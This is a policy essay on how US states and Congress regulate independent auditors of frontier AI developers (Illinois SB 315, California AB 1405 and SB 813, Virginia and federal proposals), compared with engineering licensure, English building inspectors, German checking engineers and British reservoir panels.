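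Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models or uses. A law could do this by covering companies whose total spending on AI research exceeds a threshold. A large developer would then have the same duties for an efficiently trained model as for one that took 10²⁶ operations. Such a law would not cover a small company that built a dangerous model on a budget below the threshold.

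Washington considers crowd size as well as height, so a low arena counts as a significant structure if more than 300 people gather in it. An AI law could similarly cover a model if it passed any one of several limits, such as the computing used to train it, the developer's spending, the number of users or the score on a test of dangerous abilities. An agency would have to revise the computing limit every year or so, whereas Washington has never needed to revise its five-story limit.

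## Laws that register or designate AI auditors

While Congress argued over licenses for AI developers, Illinois and California passed laws about the auditors who check them. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California will keep a public register of AI auditors and plans to officially designate those that meet its criteria. Neither state will require people to prove their competence before auditing a frontier developer, so neither has created a license like the structural engineer's. Two members of Congress proposed licenses for auditors in 2026, as did lawmakers in Virginia and Minnesota, but neither state enacted one.

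### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify it in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audit duty applies to developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

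The auditor mostly checks the developer's conduct. The act requires a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how the developer sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, secures unreleased weights and manages the dangers of using its models internally. The auditor reports whether the developer wrote, published and followed the framework. Since the developer chooses its own thresholds, the auditor checks it against standards it set itself, unlike a building inspector, who applies a code that the owner didn't write.

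The audit could involve examining test results as well as records, because the same section of the act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A diligent auditor therefore has to check whether the developer's public claims about its models are true. The audit doesn't have to cover the duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

Auditors get access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make them read this material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. They then write a report that describes their methods, the developer's internal controls and any material deviations from the rules. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

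Although this signature resembles an engineer's seal, it carries no license number because Illinois doesn't license AI auditors. The act asks for "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people who understand the safety of frontier models. No agency checks this in advance, so in practice the developer decides whether its own auditor is competent. The attorney general could presumably argue in court that an audit by an unqualified firm doesn't count. But the act's penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to developers. An auditor who signs a careless report faces no penalty under the act and can keep taking clients.

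A developer in Illinois can release a model without waiting for an audit, whereas a missing engineer's seal holds up a building permit. The auditor reviews the developer's conduct afterwards, and one annual audit would have covered all three of Anthropic's Fable releases between June and November 2026. If the auditor finds that a developer ignored its framework, which is itself a violation, the attorney general can sue, but the model stays on the market in the meantime.

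Illinois will register the large frontier developers that need an auditor, but it will not have a list of people qualified to audit them. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives 2028 as the law's starting date, but this duty begins a year earlier. The statement identifies the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the state publishes a list of the companies that have filed. Filing does not involve a test of competence. A company that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

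### California's register

California's AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026. From January 1, 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers only audits that assess the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

This is an audit of controls, so a team that only measures whether a model can break into computer networks probably doesn't have to register. The act also defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, which should exclude academics and journalists who test models on their own initiative. California has therefore mostly avoided the problem in Oregon, where the engineering board fined a man for publishing his own traffic calculations.

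An auditor registers by submitting its business name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds and a description of up to 500 words. It must also submit a standard operating procedure that cites the auditing standards it applies and gives the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The agency publishes this information, except for trade secrets, and issues a registration number that the auditor must display in its advertising. The agency must state beside the register that it doesn't endorse any auditor. The PCAOB similarly warns accounting firms not to present their registration as a mark of quality.

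The act requires registration but does not create a license, because it gives the agency no grounds to reject an unqualified applicant who supplies the information and pays the fee. It is also a little uncertain whether auditors can be compelled to register, because the enforcement section covers registered auditors and sets no fine for those who never register. The attorney general might still be able to act against them under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

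Competence matters more after registration, when an audit firm must assign people who together have the knowledge and skills for the job, including any specialized expertise. The agency can adopt additional professional standards, expressly including standards of competence, and remove firms that violate them from the register. It could use these powers to make registration much more like licensing without new legislation.

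A registered auditor must give the client a report on what it examined, what it found and how the client could fix any deficiencies. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, such as matters within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and material gaps in access to systems or evidence. This is one of the best provisions in the act, because a developer can't rely on an auditor to stay silent about being denied access to its weights.

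The signed statement in the report is weaker because it confirms that the audit followed the act's requirements but doesn't certify the findings. An AI auditor can be a corporation, so the law doesn't clearly require any individual to sign. Illinois is stricter and requires a named lead auditor to certify the results.

### Conflicts of interest and removal

AB 1405 bars auditors from taking on an audit if they have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee from the client doesn't count as such a relationship. Auditors can't evaluate systems they designed or operated for the client. Someone who worked for the client and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit.

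The rule on auditors going to work for their clients got weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can begin negotiating the day after it ends. Because the field has few employers, an auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer has good reason to try to impress the client during the audit.

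Under AB 1405, anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can then investigate, and any violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the register and referring the case to the attorney general. The agency must first give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Since an auditor who loses its registration can't lawfully sell covered audits, AB 1405 resembles engineering licensure more in its discipline than in its entry requirements.

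The agency will have difficulty finding out about bad audits. It can investigate only after receiving a report, and the act doesn't require it to inspect audits routinely. The audit report goes to the client, who may be happy with a lenient one, and the act doesn't require the client to publish it. An auditor's employees are most likely to know what went wrong, and the act sensibly protects them from retaliation if they report it.

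Registered auditors may have little covered work at first. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a July analysis for legislators, found that California had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits. Several bills, including the state's 2025 frontier AI law, had contained one but lost it before they passed. A developer can still commission a covered audit voluntarily. It is less clear whether an Illinois audit counts as one when the auditor works in California. The two states require many of the same controls, but the questions on the registration form are about California laws.

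### The accountants' exemption

AB 1405 requires accountants to register like other AI auditors, but then largely lets licensed accountants and accounting firms follow their own profession's rules. If they comply with California's accountancy law and the professional standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), AB 1405 treats them as meeting its requirements on independence and competence. They also don't have to follow its detailed list of report contents, as long as their reports address the same subject matter. The same applies to a firm's employees when they act within the scope of its permit.

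The exemption also affects discipline. If the agency concludes that an accountant in good standing has violated the act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy. The board investigates under its own procedures and tells the agency what it found and did.

A second set of rules for accountants could add cost without adding much protection, because they already have an entry exam, a code of conduct and a board that can take away their licenses. They are the only group on the register whose members all hold a license of some kind. But the license tests accounting, and an accountant's training is more useful for checking whether a developer kept proper records or followed its approval process than for judging whether a set of simulated cyberattacks was realistic. The AICPA's code does require competence, so a careful firm would hire specialists to judge the simulated attacks.

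An established profession has thus gained an advantage in related work that its own exam doesn't cover, as Illinois architects did with skyscrapers in 1897. This advantage is much smaller, because people outside the profession can still register and compete for the same audits.

### Designation under SB 813

California's SB 813, signed on the same day as AB 1405, creates a higher status, the independent verification organization (IVO). The Government Operations Agency will be able to designate AI auditors as IVOs if they have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish application requirements, criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The act sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

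Some accounts of the law are out of date. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes a California AI Standards and Safety Commission that would designate the IVOs. Earlier versions of the act included a commission, but the text farther down the page does not. The legislature instead gave the job of designating IVOs to an existing agency, advised by working groups.

An applicant submits its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. The agency's procedures for ending a designation must take into account misrepresentations, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. An IVO must also report every year on its methods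 and any relevant changes in its funding.

Fathom, which sponsored the bill, sees an advantage in IVOs bringing their own methods. In the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), it argues that IVOs can adjust their oversight as the technology and its risks change, unlike "static regulatory regimes". It compares IVOs with private bodies that set standards for financial reporting and green buildings. AI testing does change too quickly for a legislature to write the methods into a statute.

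The drawback is that two IVOs may judge the same model differently, because AI auditors have no equivalent of the building code that structural engineers share. If IVOs can choose their own methods, developers can choose the IVO whose methods suit them. The agency could limit this by requiring every IVO to report certain results in the same way.

SB 813 also doesn't specify how safe a model should be. The July version would have had the commission write a minimum standard for compliance with the law and an advanced standard for safer systems. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization that supported the bill, praised this part in particular because the state would set the outcomes it wanted and independent experts would verify them. The enacted law keeps the experts but drops both standards, so a designated IVO can say that California accepts its expertise, but not that a model meets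 a California safety standard.

The working groups that help develop the criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Professions usually help write their own entry requirements, but these engineers work for the companies that IVOs will assess. This is roughly equivalent to property developers helping to write the structural engineering exam. The engineers know things that the agency needs to learn, so the agency would be wise to consult them but leave the final decisions to people who don't work for those companies.

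SB 813 creates a form of certification, because auditors without the designation may still assess AI models. From 2029, an IVO that carries out covered audits will also need to register under AB 1405. SB 813 doesn't penalize an auditor for falsely claiming to be an IVO, so the title is less protected than "professional engineer", although false advertising laws may apply. No developer has to hire an IVO, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary.

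### From immunity to evidence

The March 2025 version of SB 813 had the attorney general designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. The bill originally gave developers a strong incentive to take part, because a developer whose model was certified would have had a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional.

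The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives an example of what immunity from lawsuits could mean. A company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them kills a pedestrian, the family can't recover damages from either the company or the developer. The committee also worried that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients. Fathom had told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify as certifiers, and that Fathom was one of them. Immunity would have been extremely valuable for a private organization to sell, though Fathom's interest in selling it doesn't make its arguments wrong.

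In April 2025 McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which an injured person could overcome with contrary evidence. The change removed most of the developer's protection, because in an ordinary negligence suit the injured person has to prove carelessness anyway. By January 2026 the Senate's list of the bill's provisions no longer included the presumption, although the cost estimate in the same document still mentioned it.

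The final rule came from amendments in an Assembly committee that July. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A jury can hear about the audit and decide how much weight to give it. Consumer Attorneys of California had opposed the original bill, arguing that courts could already consider whether a company followed sound standards. If so, the final rule changes little. Cooley warns that an audit's findings could also become evidence against the developer.

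This rule is much better for people injured by AI systems, but it removes the main reason for a developer to hire an IVO. Developers might still want one to reassure customers or government buyers. That may not be enough, judging by how few people wanted the software engineering license when no law required companies to hire license holders.

### Licensing bills in Virginia, Minnesota and Congress

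The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, would have required independent verification organizations (IVOs) to get a license from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA). Applicants would have had to list the risks they wanted to verify, and propose an acceptable level for each and ways to measure it. VITA could have licensed an applicant for some of these risks but not others. An organization that was good at testing for cyberattacks but knew little biology would have received a license for cyberattacks only. This is stricter than engineering licensure in most states, where engineers get one general license.

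It was also unusually strict about failure, requiring VITA to revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO had verified caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent. Suppose an IVO verifies 50 models and accepts a 1 percent annual chance of such harm from each. If the risks are independent and every estimate is correct, the chance that at least one model causes harm within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent, so the IVO could easily lose its license without having made a mistake. VITA could let the IVO "cure" the problem first, but it is hard to see how anyone would cure an injury that had already happened. Missouri's licensing board, by contrast, could judge the Hyatt engineers by their conduct, whether or not the walkways fell.

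Although the bill was strict, it might not have reserved much work for licensed organizations. It defined an IVO as an organization with a license and required a license of anyone acting as an IVO, so an unlicensed firm could perhaps have assessed the same models under another name. Developers also did not have to hire an IVO.

The Virginia General Assembly passed a study requirement instead of the license. *Chapter 426* required the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) to study independent verification and report by November 1, 2026. JCOTS had to examine the feasibility of licensing only if it recommended a verification framework.

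Minnesota's bill made less progress. The House version would have licensed IVOs and created an advisory council in the state's Department of Commerce, according to track.mn's *HF4544*. The Senate version went to a committee on March 23, according to track.mn's *SF4636* (2026). It was still there in June, after the regular session had ended.

The federal proposal is the most complete. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs, set their qualifications and standards of practice, and suspend or revoke their licenses. Large frontier developers would have to engage a licensed IVO twice a year, so only license holders could perform the required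 audits. The center would receive the results and could refer problems to the attorney general.

If Congress passed such a law, a developer might be able to follow it instead of the Illinois rules, because SB 315 lets the state recognize federal requirements that are at least as strict and include independent audits. But a discussion draft is an early step that members of Congress use to collect comments before they introduce a bill.

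### What each scheme lacks

None of the AI schemes has all the main parts of engineering licensure: required work for license holders, a test of competence, discipline for bad work, and the power to hold up a project.

| | Must developers hire an auditor? | Who tests the auditor's competence? | Who can remove a bad auditor? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody, apart from the developer | Nobody | Registration of developers, with no list of auditors |
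| California AB 1405 | No | Nobody at entry | The state agency, after a complaint; the accountancy board handles accountants | Compulsory registration |
| California SB 813 | No | The state agency, for auditors that want the designation | The state agency, which can end the designation | Certification |
| Virginia SB 384, as introduced | No | VITA, for each risk | VITA | A license in name, perhaps closer to certification |
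| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, twice a year | The federal center | The federal center | Licensure |

Even the federal draft would leave gaps. It would license organizations, while engineering boards license individuals, so someone who did a careless audit could move to another licensed organization. Audits would happen on a regular schedule, and a developer wouldn't need one to release a model. None of these schemes gives an auditor the engineer's power to stop a project by refusing to sign.

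The lack of an agreed standard would be the hardest gap to fill. Illinois refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and AB 1405 requires widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Both phrases make sense for checking records and controls, but there are few accepted or recognized standards yet for testing whether a frontier model is dangerous.

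### Starting with a list

Business groups have argued that AI auditing is too immature to regulate. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an early version of AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was concerned because the field was still developing and audits were costly. In a later letter opposing the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent."

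Their letter is a better argument for licensing than against it. The groups wanted AI auditors to be independent professionals with certified expertise, clear standards and consequences for misconduct, which nearly describes a state-licensed engineer. AB 1405 provides some of those consequences but no certification. Legislators have been in an awkward position because companies object to mandatory audits while there are no qualified auditors, and few people will train as auditors until companies have to hire them.

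TechNet's objection to a patchwork of state rules is stronger. It pointed out that Ohio was considering its own IVO proposal and Connecticut a pilot program, and that the states might end up with different ideas of good practice. An auditor that had to satisfy five states' incompatible methods would spend time on paperwork it could have spent on testing. American engineers had a similar problem until their state boards set up a national council in 1920.

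Starting with a register still seems reasonable, because it costs little and doesn't require the state to identify good auditors before it knows how. By the time California's agency considers adding a test of competence, it will have operating procedures to compare and perhaps some misconduct reports to learn from. The main risk is that clients will treat a registration number as a sign of quality, even if the agency adds a disclaimer.

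Illinois could reduce its own gap by requiring auditors to hold a designation from California or another state, but it would have to wait for one. California's criteria are due on January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so some developers may hire their first auditors before California has designated any.

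## Who chooses and pays the checker

From 2028, large AI developers in Illinois will choose and pay the auditors that review their conduct. Even a skilled auditor will know that a harsh report could lose it next year's contract. England has faced this problem since the 1980s, because builders there can choose who checks most of their work against the building regulations.

### Private inspectors in England

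The Building Act 1984 let builders hire a private "approved inspector" instead of using the local council for building control. The inspector sent the council a notice, checked the work and certified it if it complied. The government wanted to give builders more choice and make the service more efficient. According to the Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up after the Grenfell inquiry, one organization was the only private provider until a wider approval scheme opened in 1997. Many firms then joined, and builders often chose them for speed and flexibility.

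Only councils could formally order a builder to correct illegal work. If a client refused to fix a problem, the private inspector had to hand the project back to the council, and would probably lose the client. The Panel heard that some firms put this off to protect the relationship, which left councils with difficult projects at short notice.

In 2024 the Grenfell inquiry found that approved inspectors had a commercial interest in winning and keeping customers, which conflicted with their duty to protect the public. It found a similar conflict in the councils, which competed for the same work. Both kinds of inspector often preferred helping applicants get approval to enforcing the rules strictly.

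Grenfell Tower is an imperfect example, because no private inspector worked on the refurbishment. Kensington and Chelsea council owned the tower and also did the building control. In its first statement of the problem, the Building Control Independent Panel (2025) noted that the inquiry also blamed the council's building control service for lacking capacity. A public body can therefore fail as an inspector even when no customer is paying it, and it has a conflict of interest when it checks its own projects.

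### Competent inspectors under commercial pressure

By the time the Panel started work, English inspectors already had to prove their competence before they could register. The Health and Safety Executive's *Building Safety Regulator insight* (2026) lists the other new rules, including a code of conduct for inspectors, conduct rules for private firms, and inspections of the organizations that do building control. Parliament had also taken away builders' choice of checker for higher-risk buildings and given the work to the Building Safety Regulator, but builders could still choose who checked all other buildings.

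The Panel found that the conflict remained despite all of this. It met monthly for about a year, invited written evidence and visited inspectors around England. It praised the inspectors as skilled and committed, but concluded that the system relied on their professionalism to resist pressure from clients. It heard of ordinary houses and extensions that nobody inspected until they were finished, so structural defects went undetected. In 2012 and 2013 the government had removed several stages at which builders had to notify the council, which made it easier for clients to shop around for an inspector who would visit less often.

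This evidence is mostly testimony. The Panel's report doesn't compare defects in buildings inspected by private firms with defects in those inspected by councils, so it is stronger evidence that inspectors are under pressure than of how many unsafe buildings resulted. Private ownership may not be the main problem either. In the research for the Health and Safety Executive, the regulator's own auditors thought private firms were generally better prepared for inspections than councils and had more resources.

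The Panel recommended that builders eventually no longer choose their inspectors. A smaller number of large public bodies would take over the legal functions of nearly 250 council services, and would assign each project an inspector based on the project's risk and the competence and capacity of the available inspectors. Private firms would keep doing much of the work. During the transition, a builder could name a preferred inspector, but the public body would decide.

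The Panel also proposed changes that could come sooner. The government would consider requiring inspections at fixed stages of common projects, so that firms couldn't win work by offering fewer visits. Private firms would gain the power to order a builder to comply or stop, so they could be strict without giving up the job. This is a sensible change, but a firm would still worry whether the builder would hire it again.

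In a cautious response, the UK government accepted the Panel's overall diagnosis and promised further analysis, with consultation where necessary, according to the summary in its *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026). In the full text, reproduced in Socotec Building Control's *Building Control Independent Panel* (2026), the government accepted the principle that regulatory decisions "must be insulated from commercial incentives" and promised £55 million over three years for the workforce, but didn't commit to ending builders' choice of checker. In September it marked the inquiry's two recommendations on building control as complete, because they required only that a panel consider the questions.

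There are good reasons to move slowly. The Panel reports that England is already about 2,000 inspectors short and another 1,500 will probably retire by 2035. Taking away developers' choice of checker can also cause delays. After the Building Safety Regulator took over higher-risk buildings, many developers waited far longer than the official 12 weeks for permission to start building new ones, and they couldn't take their applications elsewhere.

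### Germany's checking engineers

German states can use private engineers as checkers without letting the builder choose them. A *Prüfingenieur*, or checking engineer, usually runs a private practice but reviews other engineers' structural calculations on behalf of the local building authority. Bavaria's interior ministry, the Bayerisches Staatsministerium des Innern, set out the state's rules in its *Verordnung über die Prüfingenieure, Prüfämter und Prüfsachverständigen im Bauwesen* (2007).

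Applicants need a civil engineering degree and at least ten years of relevant experience, including five years of preparing structural calculations and one of supervising construction. They must also satisfy an examining committee that their abilities are above average. The committee can set written and oral exams, which a candidate may retake only twice. The written exam lasts six hours under a model regulation for all the states by the Bauministerkonferenz, the conference of German building ministers.

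For "special buildings", which include high-rises and hospitals, the authority must either check the calculations itself or assign the job to an engineer. In a December 2025 circular, *Vollzug der Verordnung über die Prüfingenieure, Prüfämter und Prüfsachverständigen im Bauwesen (PrüfVBau)*, Bavaria's building ministry reminded local authorities that they alone pick the engineer. They must spread the work evenly among suitable engineers in the region and ignore the wishes of the builder, the architect and the structural designer. If a builder commissions a checking report in advance, the report is invalid. Once the engineer has started, the authority can't take the job away just because the builder asks.

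The authority hires the engineer and owes the fee, then charges it to the builder, who has no say over the price. The fee depends on the building's value and which of five classes of structural difficulty it belongs to. If the basic fee for checking the calculations is €10,000, checking the construction drawings adds €5,000. For some work that doesn't fit this formula, engineers charge a fixed hourly rate, currently €142 including tax. Discounts are illegal, and engineers are not allowed to answer a builder who is collecting quotes.

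For this fee, the engineer checks whether the structural calculations are complete and correct, then visits the site to spot-check whether the contractor is following them. Engineers must refuse a job if they, their employees or their partners have already worked on the project, for example as its designer or contractor.

The Bavarian system still lets builders put some pressure on checkers. For certain other checks, the builder directly hires a *Prüfsachverständiger*, or checking expert. The fee for structural work is the same, and experts must tell the authority if they can't certify it. But checking engineers normally qualify as checking experts too, so an engineer who is strict when checking a builder's hospital might lose that builder's private work.

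### Britain's reservoir engineers

British reservoir owners choose their own checkers, but only from panels of engineers that the government controls. Parliament began this system in 1930, after the dam failures above Dolgarrog, and later strengthened it in the Reservoirs Act 1975. In England it covers reservoirs that can hold at least 25,000 cubic meters of water above the surrounding ground, about ten Olympic swimming pools. Ministers appoint engineers to the panels for five years at a time, after consulting the Institution of Civil Engineers.

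The owner of a high-risk reservoir needs two kinds of panel engineer. A supervising engineer monitors the reservoir continuously and may be one of the owner's employees. An inspecting engineer examines it thoroughly at least every ten years, and can't be an employee of the owner or have any connection with the engineer who built it. The inspection covers the dam, the spillway that carries away floodwater, and anything else that might affect safety. The owner pays both engineers at a rate they agree on.

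The inspecting engineer's safety recommendations are legally binding. The Environment Agency, which enforces the act in England, gets a copy of the report. It can prosecute an owner who ignores the recommendations, or arrange the repairs and bill the owner. An owner who thinks a recommendation is unreasonable can take it to an independent referee. If the owner never appoints an engineer, the agency can appoint one at the owner's expense.

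Under this arrangement the owner still pays, but it is much harder to suppress an unwelcome report. Inspectors also depend less on repeat business, because the next full inspection may be ten years away and there are many other owners. No one in Britain has died in a reservoir failure since 1925, though better dam design must be part of the reason. Inspections can still miss problems. In August 2019, about nine months after a statutory inspection, part of the spillway at Toddbrook Reservoir in Derbyshire collapsed, and around 1,500 people had to leave their homes.

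### Repeat business in AI auditing

California's SB 813 lets a company pay market rates to its IVO, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't stop the company from hiring a different IVO next time.

Suppose a developer pays its auditor $2 million for each annual audit, and rehires it with a probability of 90 percent after a clean report and 50 percent after a harsh one. An auditor that writes only clean reports can expect 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 more audits. If it writes one harsh report and then only clean ones, it can expect 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 5. The harsh report therefore reduces the auditor's expected future work by four audits, worth $8 million in fees, even though the fee for the current audit is the same either way.

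AI auditors are more exposed to this pressure than reservoir engineers. Illinois requires an audit every year, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. An auditor known for being difficult could lose most of its market.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. From 2009 to 2011, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the rules for about half of the factories in the study, chosen at random. Auditors for these factories were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other technicians rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accuracy. They were about 80 percent less likely than the other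 auditors to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. A smokestack is also easier to recheck than an AI audit. A regulator could rerun a sample of an auditor's tests on the same model, but that wouldn't show whether the tests were realistic.

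### Assignment, a levy or a fixed term

A regulator could assign AI auditors the way a Bavarian authority assigns checking engineers. An auditor that did no other work for the developer would then have no reason to please it to get the next job. The developer could object to an auditor for having a conflict of interest or lacking the right skills, but not for being strict.

Letting the regulator assign auditors would give it a good deal of power. After the improvised restrictions on AI models in June 2026, a developer might reasonably fear that an administration would send a hostile auditor to a company it disliked. Choosing at random from a list of qualified auditors would reduce this danger.

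The regulator might also have conflicts of interest. The Panel was concerned that England's Building Safety Regulator both makes decisions about higher-risk buildings and oversees the rest of the system. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license auditors, though it also tests models. If CAISI had tested a model and found nothing wrong, it might not welcome an auditor finding a problem.

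Under a pooled levy, every developer that needs an audit would contribute to a fund, and the fund would pay the auditors. Suppose six developers with combined revenue of $150 billion need audits costing $3 million each. A levy in proportion to revenue would take 0.012 percent, so a small developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $60,000 instead of $3 million. But if developers could still choose their auditors, the levy would do little to make auditors independent, because an auditor would want the developer to choose it again.

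The fund would also have to set its rates high enough to compete with private employers. Bavaria bases its hourly rate on a senior civil servant's salary, which wouldn't attract many people who could work for a frontier developer. The Panel heard that some English councils lose newly trained inspectors after only a few years because private firms pay more.

Under a fixed term, the developer would choose an auditor once, for perhaps four years. It couldn't dismiss the auditor early without a good reason, or reappoint it afterward. In the example above, a harsh report in the first year would no longer put the next three audits at risk. The auditor would also have time to learn how the company works. But it would still need other clients when the term ended, and those clients might prefer a more lenient auditor. The law would have to stop the developer from rewarding the auditor in other ways,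 such as through consulting contracts or jobs for its staff.

An insurer could also choose and pay the checker. Some English firms sell building control together with a warranty on the finished home. The Panel thought this could encourage better work, since the warranty provider has to pay for defects later. But it also heard that the warranty fee lets firms charge too little for building control. An AI insurer would have a similar reason to want an honest audit, but only for losses its policy covered. The worst disasters people fear from AI would cost far more than any insurer could pay.

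### Too few auditors to assign

The strongest argument for letting developers choose their auditors is that a regulator may have hardly anyone to assign. Bavaria can spread its work evenly because it has many engineers who can check the same calculations. Few organizations know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and some of those that do have worked closely with the developers. If a regulator excluded everyone with a past connection to the company, it might have to send an auditor who wouldn't recognize a serious problem. The public could be worse off than with a skilled auditor picked by the developer.

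Outside evaluators have mostly relied on developers to grant access voluntarily, so even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Illinois addresses part of this problem by giving auditors a legal right to the material they reasonably need. Any system that assigns auditors to developers would need a similar right, or developers could be more helpful to the auditors they liked.

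A shortage of auditors is a good reason to delay full assignment, but several of the other protections don't require more of them. A state could keep a list of approved auditors, as Britain does for reservoirs, and let each developer name the one it prefers, but the regulator would make the final decision. The auditor would serve a fixed term and send its full report to the regulator and the developer at the same time. As more organizations learned to do the work, the regulator could start assigning audits at random, beginning with audits of record-keeping and security controls, because qualified people are easier to find for those.

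## What licensing does to safety, prices and supply

A strict license would shrink the already small pool of AI auditors, so legislators need to know what the public would gain. Engineering offers little evidence on this, because no study seems to have compared collapses in places that license structural engineers with collapses in similar places that don't.

Such a study would be hard to do because serious collapses are rare. Suppose 25 states license structural engineers and 25 don't, each unlicensed state has one fatal collapse a decade, and licensing halves that. Over ten years, researchers would expect 25 collapses in the unlicensed states and 12 or 13 in the licensed ones, a gap barely large enough to rule out chance. Researchers also have no unlicensed states to study, because every state has licensed engineers since 1947.

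### Looking for harm in Ontario

Without such comparisons, people argue from individual failures. *Case Studies* (2010), a paper in favor of separate structural licenses, describes a building in Cocoa Beach, Florida, that collapsed during construction and killed several workers. Its engineers didn't know they had to check a concrete slab for shear, the kind of force that can push a column through a floor. But Florida had licensed engineers for decades, so the case also shows that an engineer can hold a general license and still have a dangerous gap in their knowledge. Structure magazine (2017) published a claim that structural licensure saves lives. According to the magazine, opponents reply that the lack of failures shows the ordinary license is enough.

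Ontario's engineering regulator, PEO, made a more systematic attempt. The province lets unlicensed employees do engineering work on the machinery their employer uses to make its products, and PEO wanted to end this exception. PEO's *Repeal of the Industrial Exception Data Gathering and Analysis Research Project* (2017) searched ten years of workplace safety prosecutions for injuries that the exception might have caused. It started with 833 press releases and ended up with reports on 99 incidents. Unlicensed people had done the engineering in four of these, two of which were fatal. In one, steel columns rolled off a homemade cart with no side rails and crushed a worker.

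PEO didn't count the injuries from equipment that licensed engineers had designed, so the project has no comparison group and its four cases can't show that unlicensed work is more dangerous. Missing or ignored procedures, such as locking a machine before cleaning it, caused 41 of the incidents, more than faulty equipment did. Eight incidents involved machines that had been through a formal safety review, and in five of those the company hadn't carried out the reviewer's recommendations.

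Comparing Ontario with the rest of Canada doesn't settle whether the exception makes work less safe either, although PEO says no other province has an exception this broad. In 2014 Ontario had a bit under half of the country's manufacturing workers, 50 percent of the deaths in manufacturing and 21 percent of the injuries. Its share of deaths was slightly higher than its share of workers, which might indicate a small problem, but its share of injuries was much lower. The legislature heard the regulator's case and voted in March 2017 to keep the exception.

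### Steamboats and the boiler code

Boilers provide better evidence than buildings because they used to explode often. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated the number of steamboat boiler explosions per million passenger-miles on America's western rivers. Congress passed two safety laws in the period they studied. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. It required inspections but didn't specify what inspectors should check, and boat owners paid the inspectors $5 a visit.

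The 1852 law was much stronger. Federal inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. The law also capped working pressures, required safety valves, and let inspectors license pilots and the engineers who ran the boilers. Over the next eight years, the explosion rate averaged about 63 percent below its earlier trend.

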